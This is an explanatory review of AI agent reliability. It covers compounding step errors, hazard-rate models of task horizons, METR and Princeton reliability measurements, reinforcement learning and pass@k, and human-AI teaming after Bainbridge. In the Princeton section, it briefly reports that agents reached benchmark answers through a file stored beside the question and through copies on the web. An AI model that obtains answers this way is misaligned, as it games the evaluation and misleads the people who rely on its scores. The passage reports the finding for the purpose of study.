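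They tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, its chance would not have fallen below even until turn 69. An even chance at turn 15 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 95.5 per cent per turn.

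Larger models lasted longer, even though the task needed no more knowledge or planning than the smaller models already had. The benefit of size showed no sign of running out, although at most four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, but they had trouble when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

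The models' accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, even though Sinha and colleagues judged each answer against the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake wasn't counted again. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, but even these became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a list of wrong totals may well continue with another wrong total.

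The experimenters inserted the errors themselves, so this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, at least on this task. But not all language models show this effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, where they write out reasoning before they answer, were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training by reward may have weakened the tendency to continue the pattern. Another possible reason is that the set-up deleted their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh.

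*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later tested ways to stop such errors from persisting. When a running count was corrupted, the error carried into the model's later answers. A single reminder did not reliably prevent this, but no counting errors appeared when an exact statement of the count preceded every message. The experimenters knew the right count, whereas an agent at work would need some way to find it.

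Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single answer while succeeding at least 80 per cent of the time. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If accuracy was the same at every step, it was about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.95 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. Adding numbers is a narrow test, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

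### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count in most real work. The philosopher Toby Ord counted minutes instead in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He used data from METR, which tests AI agents and reports their *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate.

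Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, if it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. The minutes are those a skilled person would need, however fast the agent works. Success then declines with length as a radioactive substance decays:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Setting the right-hand side equal to s gives t = h × ln(s)/ln(0.5). For 80 per cent success, the ratio of logarithms is 0.223/0.693, or 0.322, and for 99 per cent it is 0.01005/0.693, or about one seventieth. An agent with an even chance at a ten-hour task could therefore do tasks of a little over three hours with 80 per cent success, but only tasks of less than nine minutes with 99 per cent success.

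This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps, so here too, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord also pointed out that, whatever the shape of the curve, dividing the hazard at every moment by some number multiplies the horizons at all success rates by that number. A steady fall in the hazard would therefore be enough to lengthen horizons steadily.

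He thought that METR's data fitted a constant hazard fairly well, and took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure is fatal. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after seeing the data fitted with a Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

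With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, so the agent with an even chance of completing a ten-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. Another curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty is a serious problem because many jobs are worth giving to an agent only if it nearly always succeeds.

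The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if agents don't get steadier during any of them. Suppose an agent makes an error on 0.1 per cent of steps in half its tasks and on 5 per cent in the other half. At 20 steps it succeeds in 67 per cent of tasks overall. With a constant hazard, that would fall to 13 per cent at 100 steps. In this example it falls only to 46 per cent, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier half.

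In the single-author preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point and proposes getting around it by running each task more than once. If the hazard within each task is constant, an agent should succeed twice at a one-hour task exactly as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task, since either way it completes two hours of work. Two successes at the one-hour task would be rarer than that if the hazard fell during the task, and more common if it rose.

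Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human completion times. The method assumes, among other things, that short and long tasks have the same spread of difficulty, which these data can't confirm. Even a rising hazard might mean only that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person.

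### Unequal steps and errors that spread

Averages can also mislead within a single task. Suppose an agent doing a 100-step job gets each of 99 steps right 99.9 per cent of the time and the remaining step right half the time. Its average accuracy is 99.4 per cent, for which the formula gives a 55 per cent chance of completing the job. The true chance is 45 per cent. Eliminating every error on the 99 easy steps would raise it only to 50 per cent, so anyone improving the agent should work on the hard step.

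Experiments confirm that tasks of the same length aren't interchangeable. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on three families of tasks at various lengths. Success fell with length wherever the task was at all difficult for the model, and for most models it fell fastest on the same family. The structure of the task mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

The formula also treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, using human judgements of where each run first went wrong. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer through a terminal, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

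When errors cluster, an agent can go longer before its first mistake, but more mistakes are then likely to follow. If the software rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8 per cent of all steps would be wrong. If those errors were independent, an agent would have an even chance of completing 14 steps without a mistake. Because they cluster, it would have an even chance of completing about 23.

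These rates don't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task could produce both. The experiment with inserted errors is better evidence that it does, but it involved only sums. Some failures also don't fit a model in which each step is either right or wrong. In about 43 per cent of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

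### What repair does to the formula

Agents do repair some of their mistakes. In the simplest case, an agent repairs each mistake with probability r, immediately and without side effects. A step then leaves a lasting error only if the agent gets it wrong and fails to repair it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The agent behaves like one that never repairs anything but has the higher accuracy

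p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

With p = 0.99 and half of all errors repaired, the lasting error rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so p′ is 0.995. The agent makes mistakes as often as before, but the task length it has an even chance of completing doubles from 69 steps to 138. If it repaired nine errors in ten, that length would be 693 steps, the same as for an agent that repairs nothing but gets only one step in a thousand wrong.

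Measured repair rates can be much lower than one half. In a preliminary experiment in *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from 18.74 per cent of its wrong steps, as judged by a larger model. At p = 0.99, that repair rate would lengthen the 50% task only from 69 steps to about 85. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs in which they made a mistake.

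Repair still matters a good deal in successful runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 36 tasks in which 39 to 44 per cent of successful runs contained an error that the agent noticed and fixed. If every error were fatal, all of those runs would have failed.

Mistakes can also do damage before anyone repairs them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or beyond rescue. At each step, a clean run has a 0.03 chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 0.05 chance of passing beyond rescue. Without any repair, only about one run in ten is not beyond rescue after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 0.25 chance of becoming clean again at each step, the figure rises to about six in ten.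 The numbers are invented, but they show why the speed of repair matters. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be repaired however quickly the agent notices them.

### Error reduction or capability?

A curve of success against task length can't show whether an agent makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them, because either change can produce the same p′. The formula counts repair as error reduction and doesn't cover what an agent needs to repair a mistake.

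An agent has to notice a mistake and then fix it, and it can be good at one and bad at the other. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents failed to notice their first mistake through their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, but still solved 72 per cent of the tasks because failing tests and error messages revealed those mistakes. Agents using a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. How often an agent repairs its mistakes therefore depends on its environment as well as the model, and a firm can sometimes raise that rate by adding a test.

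Without an error message or other visible sign of trouble, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar gap in a simulated survival world, where most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but neglected later stages of a job when nothing prompted them. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, evidence against the error was on record before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failures, it can't show how often agents do use such evidence.

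If a delivery agent misspells a street name and the map service returns an error, the agent needs little understanding to try another spelling. But if two hospitals share a name and the agent sends the van to the wrong one, every piece of software may report success. To catch that mistake, the agent has to notice that the hospital's district doesn't match the address on the order. If it also makes such checks in unfamiliar jobs, a general capability has lowered its error rate.

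More accurate models aren't always better at correcting their own errors, however. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66 per cent accuracy, corrected 26.8 per cent of its own errors without outside help, while the strongest model, with 94 per cent accuracy, corrected only 16.7 per cent. The stronger model's errors may have been harder to correct. After correction, about 5 per cent of its answers were still wrong, compared with about 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

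The distinction between making fewer errors and gaining capability makes most sense for a particular step in a particular kind of task. An agent that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent success on a step it could already do has reduced its errors. If it could never do a necessary step, p for that step was zero, and so was its chance of finishing the task, however well it did everything else. A later model that can do that step has gained a capability.

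Better reasoning and fewer errors per step overlap as causes of longer task horizons, because better reasoning is one way to make fewer errors. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in horizons to better reasoning, better use of software and more dependable execution. The distinction also depends on what counts as a step. Ten steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time are equivalent to one larger step that succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, so what looks like an ability to repair a program may be a low error rate on many small edits. To learn whether an improvement is general, researchers have to change the kind of task while keeping its length the same, because a longer version of a familiar task tests only whether the agent can keep going.

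## What benchmarks show about error rates and general capability

METR reports time horizons at both 50% and 80% success. Comparing them is a simple test of whether agents fail at a constant rate, because under Ord's original model the 80% horizon should always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how staff get these figures. They pay specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Staff fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time, and the horizons are the human times at which the predicted success rate is 50 and 80 per cent.

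| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 9 min |

None of the three comes close to 0.32. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also reported that Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. If the error rate had simply fallen throughout, both horizons would have grown by the same factor. The stall at 80% didn't last. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about seven times as long as Opus 4.5's, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

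### Why the ratio is so low

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64, on average.

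Random slips don't easily explain that pattern. An agent that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks something the task requires, or keeps getting the same step wrong. Even a few such tasks can lower the ratio sharply. Suppose an agent could never do 16 per cent of tasks, whatever their length, and had a constant hazard on all the others. Its ratio would be ln(0.84/0.8) / ln(0.84/0.5), or 0.09, which is Opus 4.5's figure. So the low ratio is evidence only against a hazard that is the same for all tasks.

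The way METR fits its curve may also contribute. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At 80 per cent success, t/h is (1/4)^(1/b), so the ratio depends only on b. The shape itself does little harm: a curve of this kind that matches a constant hazard at the midpoint gives a ratio of 0.37. But METR has to fit one value of b to tasks of every length, and failures on a few short tasks can flatten the whole curve.

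Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls just inside the flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate shifts the estimated horizon a lot. The flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with any model in which agents face a fixed risk of failure per minute. Under such a model, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten minutes should succeed at 87% of two-minute tasks and only 12.5% of half-hour ones.

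Fithian's result also implies that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean that ability has grown at a steady rate.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. In March METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours.

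METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system than working through a series of short tasks. Each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR's staff would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could split them among a thousand people. An agent that gets better at METR's long tasks may be making fewer mistakes, but it must also be remembering what it has learned.

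### Longer tasks, and tasks without a clear answer

By spring 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best agents. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The agent had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its limit was. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

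In November METR published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

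This split matters for the dispute between the two explanations. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and those fields show the largest gains. A general capability should carry over to tasks that a computer can't check. These results suggest it does so only partly, though two kinds of task are a small sample, and the scores came from METR's own employees.

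Others doubt that horizons are much of a guide to ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people the testers knew. METR accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that its tasks rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research are far shorter, citing data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Such company data also have a weakness, because employees choose which jobs to give an agent and may choose harder ones as it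 improves.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it would succeed at the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from success rate. They consider an agent reliable if it succeeds consistently across runs and under slightly different conditions, and if its failures are predictable and limited.

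The study covered 14 models in its first version and 15 in its final one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released them between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The study left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors.

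Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the software the agent used fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* had these scores in late November 2026:

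| Dimension | What it measures | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same results, actions and costs on repeated runs | 0.69–0.84 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches actual success | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Success survives faults, new formats and rewording | 0.84–0.99 | 0.97 |
| Safety | Few broken rules, and little harm from them | 0.77–1.00 | 1.00 |

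The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed 16.7 per cent of tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completed 80.0 per cent and scored only 0.85.

The newest models on the tracker are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable. Consistency varies widely with the type of task, and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Most agents handled software failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

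The most accurate agent's stated confidence would be almost no help to a supervisor deciding which of its results to check. The agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, which is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

The Princeton team has had to correct its measurements. Its original consistency formula gave zero to any task on which the five results were not unanimous, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. The new formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and it gives 0.36 for four out of five. The team also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA, in one case through a file stored next to the question and in others through copies on the web, and has blocked access to them.

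Under the corrected formula, an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, and success rates of 10 and 90 per cent both score 0.64. An agent's consistency therefore falls at first as it improves from always failing to usually succeeding. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a measure that didn't rise automatically with accuracy, but it means flat consistency can accompany a real improvement. Predictability also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its success rate.

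The consistency scores also help to show where failures come from. If the most accurate agent had the same 80 per cent chance of success on every task, five runs of each would give an average consistency of about 0.49, but its actual score was 0.85. Roughly 70 per cent of the variation in its results therefore came from differences between tasks, and about 30 per cent from chance differences between runs. This agrees with METR's finding about GPT-5. Reducing random errors would help this agent, but most of its failures are on tasks that it fails repeatedly. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible wherever they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent.

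In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list several ways they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, though they think high-stakes unsupervised work would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. Finally, agents would reach perfect reliability within three years on a straight-line projection of their data. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

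That last assumption makes the gap between gains in reliability and accuracy look smaller. Between the least and most accurate agents, reliability rises by a quarter as many points as accuracy. Over the same range, the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.15, while the failure rate falls from 83 to 20 per cent. If each tenfold cut in these figures counts as equal progress, reliability improves about half as much as accuracy.

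### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has the ability but not the dependability. Researchers separate the two by letting a model try repeatedly. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, a model's chance of success on each attempt, is 0.1, pass@1 is 10 per cent, pass@10 is 65 per cent and pass@128 is practically 100 per cent. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, so with p at 0.1 it is one in 100,000 for five attempts. Training that only makes an existing ability more dependable should raise pass@1 a lot but barely change pass@128.

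Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models could solve what the trained ones could. The researchers concluded that the training had helped the models find good solutions more often but had added no new reasoning ability.

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) challenged this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on chains of school maths problems. In one chain, the model calculates that a babysitter earned 10 dollars. It then multiplies that by ten to get the price of a wallet and works out how much more a girl must save. The answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter, and the model then calculates how many pages the writer produces in a year. The training rewarded only the final answer and began with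 single problems before moving to chains of up to five.

The compounding formula greatly overestimated accuracy on these chains. Before further training, the model solved 82.8 per cent of single problems, so the formula predicted that it would solve about 57 per cent of chains of three, but it solved only 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning on single problems left that figure at about 20 per cent. Training on the chains raised it to 36 per cent, although accuracy on single problems rose only to 86 per cent.

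Motwani and colleagues explain this with an extra factor. The chance of still being right after step j is

s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1),

where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else the chain demands at that point, such as carrying the last answer forward. For chains of two, their results imply that σ rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from handling the connection between problems. This limits Sinha and colleagues' argument about small gains in step accuracy, since a test of isolated steps can miss the skill that holds them together.

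On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in its training, the model beat the original when both had 128 attempts. Motwani and colleagues call this the first demonstration that such training can teach abilities the original model lacked. It is good evidence, but 128 attempts can't prove that an ability was absent, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 12 per cent chance of succeeding within 128. One could also describe the new skill as keeping track of a number, which is close to what most people mean by making fewer errors.

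The tests on other subjects are more convincing, because they change the kind of task. After the model was trained only on chained school maths, its score on logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 per cent, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it to 12.4. Its score on sentence-ordering problems roughly doubled, to 18.8 per cent, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent. But its geometry score fell from 3.7 to 2.6 per cent, and its score on a test of reasoning over long documents rose by only about three points. The model was also far smaller than those that run commercial agents.

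Neither result settles what reinforcement learning does in general. Yue and colleagues studied ordinary training, and Motwani and colleagues also found that ordinary training on single problems added little. They disagree about whether this is a limit of the method or of the problems used in training so far.

### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities, shows a strong common factor in language models' results. The research organisation Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index on the same pattern. The index assigns each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best fit the benchmark results.

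Both gains in general capability and fewer errors would produce a common factor in benchmark scores. If the error rate per step fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, success would rise from 61 to 95 per cent on a benchmark of 50-step jobs and from 37 to 90 per cent on one of 100-step jobs, without any new ability. Developers also train each new model on more material in many subjects, which would raise many scores together even if the subjects had nothing in common. METR's finding that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, from very different starting points, is ambiguous in the same way.

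Solutions to open problems are better evidence of capability, because a system can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. By September 2026, AI systems had solved problems in Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set that no person had solved. They may still have needed a great many attempts. If one attempt in 500 succeeds and a computer can recognise a correct proof, 2,000 attempts will find one 98 per cent of the time. A solution therefore shows that the system has some chance of solving the problem, but it is weak evidence of how the system would do on work where each attempt costs money or nobody can check the answer.

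The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests a different side of generality by putting an agent into small, unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed. GPT-5.5 mistook a game in which the player had to find combinations of keys for the arcade game *Breakout*, and scored zero. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions but didn't learn how the game worked. An error rate per step describes these failures poorly, since a perfectly executed plan for *Breakout* would also have scored zero.

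A later model did far better, but its score depended on the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference came entirely from the software around the model. Perhaps GPT-6 Astra could work out nearly all the games but lost track of what it had learned when the standard harness managed its records. If so, the lower score understates its ability, and the better harness removed a source of error. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, and the foundation uses that score to do so. A firm deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to test the whole system it will run.

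### Forecasting and persuasion

More capability helps only where there is room to do better than people already do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that some important fields have little such room. They believe that much of the error in forecasting world events is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. In chess, by contrast, human limits are so severe that machines play far better than people.

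They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that the predictions were imprecise, since they hadn't decided how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration or limited patience.

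A small calculation shows why the forecasting prediction is hard to test. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and each forecast is scored by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an average error of 0.21, the lowest possible. Someone who says 0.6 has an average error of 0.22, so almost all of that error is irreducible even though the forecast is off by ten percentage points. It would take about 340 questions like this one to distinguish the difference clearly from luck.

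First place in a single contest, such as the Metaculus Cup, is therefore weak evidence about who forecasts better. To count against the prediction, an AI system would have to beat trained forecasters, preferably teams of them, on geopolitical questions and by a margin that held up over several contests. If it won repeatedly but by a small margin, people could still dispute whether it was "meaningfully" better. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about irreducible error, no one could win by more than a small margin, so a large and lasting one would refute their reasoning as well as their forecast.

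Persuasion has been tested more directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The human opponents clearly meet the condition of being trained, and the margin is meaningful.

It is doubtful whether the donors acted against their own self-interest. Before Hackenburg and colleagues published, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed an experiment in which a language model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that the sum was small and that people often give to charity of their own accord. By that reasoning, the donation result doesn't refute the prediction, and neither does winning a debate, since the audience gives up nothing.

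It does weaken the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for the prediction. If professional canvassers were already near the limit of persuasion, the AI systems should not have been able to raise almost three times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that donations are a special case, or that the AI systems won through patience. The two had already set aside impatience as a minor human failing. A full test of their prediction would involve trying to persuade people to do themselves real harm, and no ethics committee is likely to approve that.

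## The case for and against designing AI as a team member

Benchmarks usually test an AI system by itself, but a factory or hospital that buys the system also has to decide what its staff will do. A common plan is to leave routine work to the machine and have a person step in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are likely to do this badly. Human-AI teaming is one attempt to give them a better role.

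### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and flow at the right level. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what you would expect. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, usually with little thought about how to support them.

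Meanwhile the operators' skills fade. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing above and below the target. After years of only watching the machine, an expert may control it like a beginner, yet has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. If the output starts to swing, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the operator's corrections.

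Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm has no such time. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

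Bainbridge thought that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a human supervisor can't do the job of checking each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only ask whether a decision seems acceptable, using the same human judgement the company had found inadequate. A doctor who has to approve the diagnoses of a more accurate AI system is in a similar position.

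To keep operators' skills from fading, she suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or having them practise on a simulator. She also argued that the machine should fail obviously, instead of quietly compensating for a fault until it is beyond control. If people have to check the machine's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

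The ironies matter most when someone has to take over quickly. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time, and the user of a coding agent can often stop it and spend an hour reading its work. But a user who no longer writes programs may gradually lose the ability to understand the agent's code.

### What teamwork requires of a machine

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two basic requirements. Users must be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next (*observability*), and to redirect it easily when they see a need (*directability*). *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) gives a longer list, based on what people do when they work together.

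Klein and colleagues start from what they call a *Basic Compact*, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, even when this sets back the parties' own immediate aims, and to tell the others before dropping out. The parties must also be able to predict and direct one another, and to maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called one of his staff to make sure they had seen it, because he couldn't tell whether anyone else had noticed it.

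Automation can erode common ground by working too smoothly. If ice forms unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the automatic controls can correct for the imbalance without alerting the crew. The crew may find out only when the controls are near their limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A good co-pilot would have mentioned the problem earlier. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early or too late. To do better, a system has to estimate how close it is to its limits and what the crew already know.

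Some of the requirements conflict. A system that adapts to its user's way of working becomes harder to predict, and the user may be reluctant to adapt to it in turn. Every signal and check also takes time, so Klein and colleagues made limiting the time and effort spent on coordination one of their ten challenges. To make systems directable, they favoured explicit policies, which are limits on a system's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code. The permissions a developer sets in an agent's harness serve a similar purpose.

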